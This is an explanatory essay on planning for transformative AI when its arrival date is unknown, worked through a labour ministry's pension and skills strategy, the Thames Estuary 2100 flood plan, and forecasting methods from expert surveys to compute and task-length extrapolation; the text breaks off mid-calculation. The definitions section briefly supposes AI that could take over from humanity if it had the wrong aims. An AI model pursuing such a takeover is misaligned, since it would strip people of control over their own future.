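# Planning for transformative AI when its arrival date is unknown and nearer shocks are likely

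## The planning problem and its basic terms

Long-range planning means deciding today what an organisation will need in ten, twenty or thirty years. For example, a labour ministry writing a twenty-year strategy for skills and pensions has to choose what colleges will train people to do, how much workers will pay into the pension system, and at what age they can draw on it. The population is ageing, so fewer workers will support each pensioner. At some point a recession or a pandemic may put many people out of work within a few months. Artificial intelligence may also take over much of the office work that the ministry trains people to do and that funds pensions through payroll contributions. Nobody knows whether that will happen in three years, in thirty, or at all.

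The ministry cannot write a separate strategy for each of these, because the same money and staff have to serve all of them. Some measures work in more than one case. A retraining service, for example, helps people who lose their jobs to a recession or to software. But other choices help in one case and do harm in another. If the ministry keeps training accountants for 2040 and AI does the accounts by 2029, it has wasted its money and the students' time. If it stops training accountants and AI comes late, the country runs short of them.

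### Three kinds of force

A planner can sort the forces the ministry faces by how fast each one moves once it has started and how well the planner can predict when it will start.

Ageing is a slow trend, meaning a change that happens over decades and that a planner can project within bounds. It has already begun, so the ministry doesn't need to forecast when it will start. Everyone who will turn 65 in the next twenty years is at least 45 today, so the ministry can count them and correct for deaths and migration. Even a sharp change in the birth rate would barely affect the workforce before the strategy ends.

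A shock is a sudden event that unfolds over days to months, such as a recession or a pandemic. The ministry cannot predict when the next one will come, but it can use the record of earlier shocks to estimate how often they occur, how severe they are and how long they last. Those estimates are enough to size a reserve fund.

For AI, the planner can answer neither question well. There are no earlier arrivals from which to estimate a frequency, and transformative AI may never arrive. People also disagree about how fast it would spread. It might take months, because software costs almost nothing to copy, or decades, because firms, laws and habits have to change first. For the ministry, a breakthrough could therefore resemble a second slow trend or the worst shock on record. A reserve fund is also less suited to a breakthrough than to a recession. It works in a recession because recessions end,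 but the old labour market might not return after a breakthrough.

### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation at large. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong aims, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He uses such a high threshold because people want many of their plans to produce results before that point, and events are likely to disrupt plans that come to fruition later.

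The ministry's strategy shows why that is a sensible place for the line. When better software changes which skills employers pay for, the ministry can revise its course lists as it always has. But the whole strategy assumes that most adults will earn wages for forty years and pay part of them into a fund, and that assumption may fail if AI crosses the line.

Others define transformative AI differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 definition required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers often turned that into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which is much more than Ord requires. The review comes from RAND, a research organisation; language models drafted most of its prose and the human authors checked it.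 Sarma and colleagues use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, mainly for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI is therefore defined by what a machine can do rather than by its effect on the world, so AGI and transformative AI could exist for some time one without the other.

A forecast with no definition at all is close to useless for planning. Lee (2026) discusses an example from October 2026 in the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"). The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and did not say what would count as AGI. His other predictions come with conditions that he can check a year later.

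A concept can be useful for planning even without a sharp threshold. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't name the step at which they entered it, but they were still right to bring ropes for the stretch with poor visibility. The concept of the cloud is most useful to them while they are planning the route from the ground, and least useful in the thin mist at its edge. A twenty-year strategy is mostly this kind of advance planning. The vagueness becomes a problem when the ministry wants a rule for what to do when AI arrives, because someone then has to decide whether it has arrived.

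### Capability, deployment and social change

Fixing the definition still leaves the date ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of an advanced AI capability into stages:

- **Capability:** a system that can do the work exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** firms and public bodies have built that ability into widely used products or workflows.
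- **Social change:** the effects begin to show, at a significant scale, in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

The RAND review points out that a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting the first stage and the economist is forecasting the last.

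A small version of the gap was visible in autumn 2026. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying how the AI company Anthropic uses its own models in research, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models that sped up the research were internal ones that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and had not released. A ministry that judged AI by the products on sale would have been assessing an older generation of models.

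How long the gaps last is disputed, and the usual evidence is weaker than it looks. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both examples and warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold, partly because capable AI systems might help with their own deployment. But the two figures measure different things. The electricity figure measures the wait between deployment and its effects. ChatGPT's user count measures deployment, so it shows that the first gap can be short but not whether the second will be.

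The wording of survey questions adds to the confusion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of full automation of labour by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap must be the time it takes to put machines to work, but this is unlikely to explain all of it, because the machines would already be better than people at everything. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how the questions were framed. The survey is old by the standards of this field, so the size of the gap is more useful to a planner than the dates themselves.

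So the ministry has to say which stage each date in its strategy refers to, and the stage will differ between chapters. Pension contributions depend on social change, since they fall when wages fall. The security of the pension records depends on capability, because a system that is good at breaking into computers can do harm before many people use it. Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same division, with safety and security measures following capability, and labour and education policy following observed economic effects, which leave more time to watch and adjust.

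The advice on education holds only if the ministry can adjust faster than the effects spread. A new qualification takes years to set up, so if office jobs disappear within two years of the first clear signs in the labour statistics, a ministry that waited for those signs will act too late. Assumptions like this can determine which policies people recommend. In 2024 war games described in the RAND review, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

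### Terms for an unknown date

The arrival date is the date on which AI crosses a stated threshold. Much of the AI literature calls an estimate of this date a "timeline". Since nobody knows the date, a planner works with an arrival distribution, which divides 100% probability among all possible dates, including never. Ord's distribution, for example, gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within the next five years. Forecasters often summarize the spread with an 80% interval, the range that leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Ord's interval runs from three years to a hundred.

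The survival probability is the chance that the breakthrough has not arrived by a given date. The term comes from the study of lifetimes and does not refer here to human survival. Based on Ord's figure, the survival probability is 80% after five years.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the breakthrough arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the rate *h* stays the same every year, the survival probability after *t* years is

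S(t) = (1 − h)^t

A steady hazard rate of about 4.4% a year reproduces Ord's figure, because 0.956^5 is about 0.80. This rate is the chance that the breakthrough arrives in a given year if it has not arrived yet. Today's chance that it will arrive in the fifth year is lower, about 3.7%, because there is a 16% chance that it will arrive before then.

If the same rate holds for the full twenty years of the ministry's strategy, the survival probability falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. This is an illustration and not Ord's forecast, since his own distribution does not follow a steady rate. Still, it should worry a ministry that treats AI's arrival as unlikely, because a 4.4% chance that looks negligible in any one budget year compounds to about 59% over the life of the strategy.

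Lead time is the time from starting a response to having it working. Ord puts the lead time of a book at about five years, from the first plan until the published book has had some effect. Suppose the ministry's new qualification takes seven years: one to design it, two to approve it and find teachers, and four to teach the first class. If the chance of the breakthrough stays at 4.4% a year, the first class has about a 73% chance of graduating before it happens.

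Lead time is also why the ministry cannot wait for better information. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, and that by then it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. The ministry does not know whether transformative AI will arrive quickly or slowly. Ord's view is about right for a fast arrival but may be too pessimistic for a slow one, in which a few years of visible deployment would give some warning.

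### The position in late 2026

By the end of 2026, measured AI progress was fast, forecasters still disagreed widely, and companies had begun to interrupt their own work. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

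*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied heavily on that report in forecasting that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that systems handle far shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. The expert panel that Lee compares with Benaich's forecast gave a median of 2050 for a demanding version of AGI, but it answered in spring, months before METR's report. The panel's caution should also be weighed against Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored past forecasts and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress over the previous eighteen months. However,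 accurate forecasts of capability gains over eighteen months would not establish when pension contributions will start to fall.

One interruption came in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Another came on 30 November, when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

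Experts disagree so widely that a ministry could find support for almost any date and pick the one that suits it. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it counts on 2027 and has no fallback for a later date.

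Few twenty-year strategies would pass that test today. To write one that does, the ministry needs to answer three questions. How can it represent ageing, shocks and AI together, when it knows such different things about each? How should it time and model a breakthrough that may come next year or never? And what will the consequences be if the plan assumes a single year for the breakthrough and that year is wrong?

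## Putting slow trends, sudden shocks and undated breakthroughs in one plan

Historians, ecologists and professional futurists each have ways to describe forces that move at different speeds. These give the labour ministry most of what it needs to plan for ageing and recessions, but much less of what it needs for AI.

### Sorting forces by speed

*The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949), by the French historian Fernand Braudel, describes change at three speeds. Mountains, coasts and climate hardly change within a lifetime. Economies and societies change over decades. Battles and treaties take days or months, and Braudel thought historians had given them far too much weight. A ministry that rewrites its twenty-year strategy after every bad month of unemployment figures makes a similar mistake. But Braudel was writing about the sixteenth century and knew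 which changes had lasted, while the ministry doesn't know which of today's changes will. A soon-forgotten AI product can look just like the start of a breakthrough in the week it comes out.

Stewart Brand, an American writer, drew a more detailed version in his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. From fastest to slowest, his "pace layers" are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature (Long Now Foundation, 2015). Innovation happens in the fast layers, while the slow ones preserve what works and limit how far the fast ones can go. The Long Now Foundation's *Pace Layers framework* adds that fast layers respond quickly to shocks while slow layers preserve memory. In a recession, for example, firms cut hours within weeks, but the pension law is still in force when they start hiring again. Brand's essay *Pace Layering* gives this as one reason some civilisations survive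 shocks.

The diagram contains no rates of change, however. Brand himself called it "a data free document", according to The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*. A planner can use it to see that pension law changes more slowly than hiring, but not to estimate how many years either takes to change or how large a shock the slow layers can absorb.

Ecologists who study resilience, the ability of a system to take a shock and keep working, describe more precisely how fast and slow changes are connected. *Drivers, "Slow" Variables, "Fast" Variables, Shocks, and Resilience* (Walker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) separates fast variables from slow ones. A fast variable is usually the thing people care about, such as this year's crop. A slow variable, such as soil organic matter, determines how badly the crop suffers when the rain fails. For the ministry, the fast variable is this year's pension income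 and the slow variable is the number of workers per pensioner. The approach depends on choosing the right variables, and on the slow ones staying nearly constant while the fast ones change.

The Three Horizons method is a workshop exercise for groups that expect one system to replace another. Andrew Curry and Anthony Hodgson describe it in *Seeing in Multiple Horizons* (Journal of Futures Studies, August 2008). Horizon one is today's system, which fits the world less well as conditions change. Horizon three is a different system that so far exists only at the margins. Horizon two is the messy period between them, when people try out innovations. *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) presents the method as a way for groups to work on hard problems whose future is uncertain.

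In Capita's practical guide *Using the Three Horizons Method* (2026), participants describe an ideal future, perhaps starting with "In ten years". They then go back to horizon two and ask whether each innovation props up the old system or prepares the new one. The ministry could usefully ask this about a small levy on company profits, which might keep a payroll-funded pension going for a few more years or grow into the fund's replacement. But starting with "in ten years" sets a date, and nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Participants also describe the future they want, so the exercise doesn't estimate how likely that future is.

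### How slow forces and shocks act on each other

The link between slow and fast forces is easiest to see in a flood. Suppose *d* is the height of a river wall, *m* is the ordinary high-tide level and *s* is the extra height that a storm adds. Water comes over the wall when

m + s > d

so the storm has to add more than d − m. As the sea rises, that margin shrinks and weaker storms, which are also more common, can cause a flood. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review from the public body that manages flood risk in England, expects once-a-century sea-level events to happen every year by the end of this century. A rise in the ordinary sea level can cause a change like that even if the storms themselves get no worse.

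Ageing similarly makes a recession more expensive for workers who keep their jobs. Each worker pays for a quarter of a pension when there are four workers per pensioner, and half when there are two. If one worker in twenty then loses their job, each remaining worker has to pay an extra 1.3% of a pension in the first case and 2.6% in the second.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre pictures this as a ball in a cup. A slow change makes the cup shallower, and a shock that would once have only rocked the ball now knocks it into the next cup. The centre attributes most such shifts to a shock and a slow change together, but people tend to notice only the shock. In an example from Hughes (2013), an exceptionally dry year is blamed for a shift in an ecosystem, when slower processes had already worn down its ability to recover. A ministry that blames a pension crisis on the last recession may likewise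 rebuild its reserve fund and leave the retirement age unchanged.

Shocks also change the slow variable. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, 2012) describes an early model by Klaus Hasselmann that splits the climate into fast weather and a slow part made up of oceans, ice and vegetation. The slow part responds to a stream of nearly random pushes from the weather. Similarly, each recession pushes some older workers out of work for good. After several recessions, the ministry has fewer contributors than it would expect from its population tables, and the next recession does more damage.

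### Where the breakthrough breaks the scheme

If AI spreads slowly, the ministry can plan for it as it does for ageing, using the methods above unchanged. A fast breakthrough is harder to plan for because these methods assume that slow things stay fixed while fast ones change. In a recession, the ministry can take the pension law, the tax system and the habit of working until 65 as given. Ord's examples of transformative AI include half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. A change of that size within a few years would affect commerce first, but governments would have to rewrite tax and pension law almost at once, and people would have to rethink what working life is for. Faster research could change even the slowest layers if it altered how long people live or how they produce energy, leaving the ministry with no stable layer to rely on while the faster ones settled.

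A breakthrough could also change which slow variables matter. If machines did most of the work, whether the country could afford its pensioners would depend on who owned the machines and how the state taxed them. The ministry's forecast of workers per pensioner could then be of little use, even if it were accurate. Ordinary shocks, even severe ones, seldom make an accurate forecast useless.

If governance and culture hold back commerce, as Brand's layers suggest, then courts, professional bodies and voters could plausibly also slow AI's effects on some of the ministry's concerns. A law that requires a licensed accountant to sign company accounts can protect that job for years. But firms don't need a licence to hire fewer junior accountants, and a criminal can use AI to break into pension records before the culture adapts. For each part of its strategy, the ministry should ask which layer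 would slow AI's effects, and be suspicious of any expected delay where it can't name one.

### A plan that holds all three: Thames Estuary 2100

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which has run since 2012, deals with a similar mix of forces. It covers the tidal defences of London and the land downstream, which protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property. According to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The best known is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London.

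Storm surges, which are abnormal rises of the sea caused by storms, are the shocks. The barrier is high enough to protect central London from a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year. Sea-level rise is the slow trend. The 2021 review put it at an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 millimetres from 1990 onwards. The change of unknown date is a rapid loss of ice from the polar ice sheets. A study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, reported in Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. In its "reasonable worst-case scenario", which includes unstable ice sheets, the sea rises more than 15 metres by 2300.

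The Agency does not try to predict the year in which any of this will become dangerous. It fixes the heights that the defences must reach at each stage and moves the dates. If the sea rises faster, the same wall has to be ready sooner. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists most of the dates that have moved so far:

| Step | Original deadline | Current deadline |
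|---|---|---|
| Raise some defences downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise some upstream defences by about 50 cm | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise downstream defences by a further 100–150 cm | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again, some by a further 50 cm | 2100 | 2090 |

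After that, the Agency expects to need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks for ships by 2120. Much later, it may have to close the river to the tide altogether.

The upstream deadline shows how slow trends and shocks interact. If the walls upstream stay low, the barrier has to close more often as the sea rises. Every closure leaves less time for maintenance, and frequent closures make the barrier less reliable in a big storm. The Agency therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls let ordinary high tides pass up the river, so the barrier can be kept for storms.

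The barrier decision moved for a different reason. London still needs the new barrier by 2070, but the Agency now allows thirty years instead of twenty for planning, approval and construction. It also raised its estimate for planning the downstream upgrades from five years to between ten and fifteen. A planner who tracks sea level accurately can still act too late if the work takes longer than expected.

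Under the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Agency checks every five years how the Thames estuary has changed, using ten indicators that range from sea level to public attitudes, and updates the whole plan every ten years. The Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) records that a summary of the 15-year monitoring review was added to its website in August 2026. The next full update should start by 2030, according to the Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, and the Agency will review all its barrier options by the same year.

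Until the Agency chooses one of the seven options, it needs rights to land for all of them, including four possible flood storage areas. This is expensive because land in the estuary is scarce. But four of the options have very similar costs and benefits, so choosing early would save little beyond the cost of holding the land, and it might commit London to the wrong site.

#### Where the plan is under strain

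The 2070 date came into doubt in August 2026, when Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior Agency officials had told ministers London may need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060. The gates have closed more often than anticipated, and Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the structure has deteriorated faster as a result. As in the resilience literature, repeated shocks have worn down the thing meant to absorb them.

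The Agency's published deadline is still 2070, and an official's warning to ministers is weaker evidence than a finished review. But if a new barrier takes thirty years from decision to operation, the Agency would have had to decide in 2020 to have one by 2050. A decision in 2030 would deliver it in 2060. The thirty years may include some slack, but the Agency would need ten years of it to meet 2050 after deciding in 2030. Officials also expect a replacement to cost at least £20 billion, according to the engineering institution IET, while the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the whole plan to 2100, including the new barrier, at £16.2 billion.

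Rapid ice loss would strain the plan much more. Estimates of it have moved in both directions. PreventionWeb reported research that lowered the worst case for this century and made a permanent dam across the estuary unlikely to be necessary before 2100. Climate London cautioned that the worst case is also the most uncertain, so the Agency has to keep measuring. A steady rise of 15 metres between now and 2300 would be about 5.5 centimetres a year, roughly fifteen times the recent rate. At that pace, the sea would rise half a metre, the height of one upstream upgrade, in nine years. A real rise would not be steady, but moving the dates forward helps little when the sea can rise that much in a third of the time it takes to build a barrier.

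The ministry can copy much of this for AI, but not all of it. Ice loss affects London through sea level, and if the sea rises faster, the first response is to build the same wall sooner. No single measure captures AI's effects, and a faster arrival may require a different response. Where AI changes only the timing, as with a larger retraining service or better protection for pension records, the ministry can settle on the step now and adjust the date later. For pension funding, where AI could change what is needed, the ministry needs something closer to the Agency's land purchases. For example, it could draft the law for a tax on profits and build the means to collect it, without yet deciding to replace payroll contributions.

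### Building the ministry's plan

The ministry can start by listing the forces it is planning for and how fast each one moves. It should then write down exactly what it doesn't know about each, because describing ageing, recessions and AI all with high, medium and low estimates would hide how different the unknowns are.

The next step is to link the forces, by asking of each pair how one would change the damage done by the other. A finished list for the ministry might look like this, with review intervals chosen for illustration:

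| Force | Speed once under way | What the ministry doesn't know | Main link | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Decades | The exact path, within a range | Leaves fewer workers to cover a recession | Every five years |
| Recession | Months | When the next one starts | Pushes some older workers out for good | Every year, and when one begins |
| Transformative AI | Months to decades | Whether and when it arrives, and how fast it spreads | Could cut the tie between wages and pensions | Every six months |

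The intervals differ because the ministry gets different amounts of warning. Let *W* be the time between the first clear sign of a change and serious damage, *L* the lead time of the response and *R* the time between reviews. In the worst case the sign appears the day after a review, so the ministry loses a whole interval before it notices. It can respond in time only if

R + L ≤ W

Suppose office jobs disappear two years after the first clear signs, and the ministry needs one year to expand its retraining service. The ministry then has to check for those signs at least once a year. Checking every six months leaves another six months to debate what the figures mean. A change in the retirement age might take ten years to prepare and phase in, but population ageing can be foreseen at least twenty years ahead, so a review every five years is enough.

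If the ministry waits for a warning before starting the seven-year qualification, and the warning comes two years ahead, the first graduates will arrive five years late. The ministry can start before any sign appears, shorten the course, or accept that the qualification will only help if AI comes late. More monitoring would not produce graduates any sooner, though it is tempting because it is cheap and looks responsible.

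Frequent reviews also carry a risk, because a ministry that reopens its whole strategy twice a year will struggle to finish a course reform. The Agency avoids this by checking its indicators twice as often as it updates the plan. The ministry could do the same for AI by checking only a few measures every six months, such as junior hiring in office jobs and the tasks that AI systems can complete. Each measure needs a trigger, a value at which a stated action or review is due. If a measure reaches a major trigger, the ministry should recheck the links in its table as well as the figures, because a breakthrough could change both.

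### How government foresight reports treat AI

A ministry would probably draw on the lists that several governments already publish. The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) projects a world population of about 9.2 billion by 2040. But it gives no year or range of years for AGI, which it defines as a system that may in future match or exceed human understanding and learning. It also lists runaway AI as an existential risk, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. None of its five scenarios for 2040 depends on an AI breakthrough, and the catastrophe in its global catastrophe scenario is a food crisis caused by climate events and environmental damage. The report came out before ChatGPT, when it was easier to defend mentioning AGI without saying much more about it.

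The 2024 edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* covers a longer period, to 2055. It sorts change into six drivers, including technology, demographic pressure and climate change, which brings AI into the main analysis. However, a driver is a force with a direction, much like a slow trend, so a list of drivers has no natural place for the probability that AI crosses a threshold by a given year. A ministry could take its figures for ageing from reports like these, but it would have to add its own estimate of how likely the AI breakthrough is to arrive in each period.

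## Turning an unknown arrival date into a probability distribution

The ministry needs to estimate the probability that transformative AI arrives in each range of years, and the probability that it never arrives. Surveys, forecasting platforms, trends in AI progress and models that count missing breakthroughs can help. Most forecasters publish less than the ministry needs, often only a median date for a threshold it would not have chosen.

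### Asking experts

Survey organisers ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do something, or how likely it is by a given year. They turn each person's answers into a curve of probability rising over time, then combine the curves. The 2023 survey used this method to get medians of 2047 for machines outperforming people and 2116 for full automation. These medians leave out most of what the researchers answered, since the 80% intervals of the combined curves run from years to centuries, according to Ord's Forethought essay.

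The medians are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, and the 2116 date was 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so some of that movement was a sensible response to news. But rewording a question about the same threshold also moves the answer by ten to fifteen years, even though it gives respondents no new evidence.

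Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will reach a milestone, either. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof.

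The Forecasting Research Institute runs the standing expert panel whose median date for AGI is 2050. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting political events). According to Lee, it defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

In the institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, and the median chance of that is 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A ministry that copied "50% by 2050" into its strategy would be leaving out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100.

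### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, anyone can enter a distribution for a question and revise it at any time. The site combines the entries, giving more weight to people with good track records. The ministry can therefore get a whole distribution without waiting for the next survey. According to Ord's essay, Metaculus users' average forecast of the wait for AGI fell from about fifty years to about five within a five-year period.

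In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave forecast dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Much the same people presumably answered both questions, so the four-year gap comes mostly from the questions' different criteria. A reference to "the Metaculus date" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the question.

These criteria make it possible to score a forecast, but they also limit what the ministry can learn. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that the platforms cover few questions and that disputes over criteria distort the answers. The ministry won't find a question about when AI will cut payroll contributions by a tenth. It could put that question to an AI forecaster, since the best of these systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. However, about a year ago the Forecasting Research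 Institute found that AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions, and the ministry's questions are mostly conditional. (If AI arrives by 2032, how far do contributions fall?)

Forecasters also get very little feedback. Nobody has a track record of predicting when transformative AI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived yet, and a good record on elections shows only that someone can judge elections.

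### Extrapolating compute and task length

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. A compute-based forecast assumes that AI will cross the threshold once developers can train it with enough compute. If it needs *R* times as much as today, and the amount available grows *g*-fold each year, the wait in years is

T = log R / log g

Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At a factor of 4.5, a thousandfold increase takes 4.6 years and a millionfold increase takes 9.2. Nobody knows *R*, so a modeller assigns a probability to each possible value and uses the formula to convert these into probabilities for arrival dates.

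Growth could also slow because money, chips or electricity run short. If compute only doubles each year after the first three years, the thousandfold increase takes 6.5 years and the millionfold increase 16.4, which is about two years longer in the early case and seven in the late one. The larger delay in the late case is one reason arrival distributions tend to have a long tail of late dates.

The estimate of compute growth is better supported than *R* because it follows from observable hardware economics and investment, while *R* is mostly judgment. Models of this kind have central estimates in the 2030s, but Sarma and colleagues warn that independent researchers have done little to validate them.

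Task length offers a measure closer to useful work. METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate, and calls this the system's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the wait until it grows from H₀ to a required length H* is

T = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used this trend to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years of work to one.

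Together, those two changes shorten a simple extrapolation by 22 months. The best horizon at 80% success was about four hours in early 2026. With 2,000 hours in a working year, three years of work is 10.6 doublings away, or 58 months at the old pace. One year of work is nine doublings away, or 36 months at the new pace. (The group's full model gives other dates because it also allows AI to speed up research.) New measurements supported the shorter doubling time, but Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The result therefore depends heavily on personal judgment, even though the calculation looks mechanical.

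Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor *U* by which AI speeds up software engineers, by estimating how quickly *U* − 1 doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, one doubling makes them twice as fast, and a second makes them three times as fast. Uplift is closer to what the group wants to predict, but engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them.

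Naam objects more fundamentally that benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks AI can complete. He estimates that, on real work inside AI companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would add only about 20 months to the benchmark date, because it amounts to five doublings at the four-month pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will be longer than 20 months, though a few months of data from one company can't establish whether it will.

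### Counting missing breakthroughs

Extrapolation assumes that continuing current trends will be enough to produce transformative AI. A planner who suspects that AI still lacks some important ideas can instead model how long it will take to find them.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that transformative AI needs *n* more technical breakthroughs and that each month has a probability *p* of producing one. Because *n* and *p* are unknown, Maresca assigns a probability to each whole number *n* between a minimum and a maximum, and describes *p* with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1. The model adds up the monthly chances to give a probability for each year. It stops after sixty years and assigns the remaining probability to "never".

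If the monthly chance of a breakthrough, *p*, were known, the average wait for *n* breakthroughs would be *n*/*p* months. Three breakthroughs would take five years on average at 5% a month and twenty-five years at 1%. At 5%, the chance of completing all three in the first year is about 2%. If any remain at the start of the second year, the chance of finishing that year is 10%, and if any remain at the start of the third, it is 17%. This chance, the hazard rate, rises because researchers have probably made some of the breakthroughs in earlier years.

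When *p* is unknown, waiting also has the opposite effect, because each year without arrival makes it more likely that the breakthroughs are hard or numerous. Households in the model update once a year by removing the year that has passed and scaling up the remaining probabilities. Suppose 20% of the probability lay in the first five years and AI did not arrive in that time. They would divide every remaining probability by 0.8, so a later year that started with 4% would now have 5%.

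Maresca calls this passive learning because households see only whether transformative AI has arrived, not how many breakthroughs have been made. Someone who knew that researchers had made two of the three breakthroughs would expect transformative AI much sooner than someone who knew only that it hadn't arrived yet. Maresca leaves for later work a version in which households also see the breakthroughs. That version would be more useful to the ministry, which can monitor progress.

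But nobody has a list of the missing breakthroughs. Maresca chose the model's settings to match forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and by Metaculus, so its curves are not independent support for either forecast. The model is more useful for showing what someone has to believe about the number and difficulty of breakthroughs to hold a given forecast.

Maresca built it to study saving. If people's share of AI labour depends on their wealth when AI arrives, they compete to save beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. The expectation of AI could therefore make government borrowing more expensive even before AI arrives.

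### The two-rate example

An invented example with only two possibilities makes the effect of waiting easier to follow. Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard rate is 20% a year or 2% a year. If AI can arrive at any moment, the survival probability after *t* years is

S(t) = ½e^(−0.2t) + ½e^(−0.02t)

where *e* is about 2.718. The median wait is the time at which S(t) reaches one half, about 9 years. The mean is much longer. It is 5 years at the fast rate and 50 at the slow one, which average to 27.5. The 80% interval runs from about one year to eighty.

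Now suppose that ten years pass and AI has not arrived. That had a 13.5% chance of happening at the fast rate and an 81.9% chance at the slow one. Since the two rates started out equally likely, the chance that the fast one is true is now

0.135 / (0.135 + 0.819) ≈ 14%

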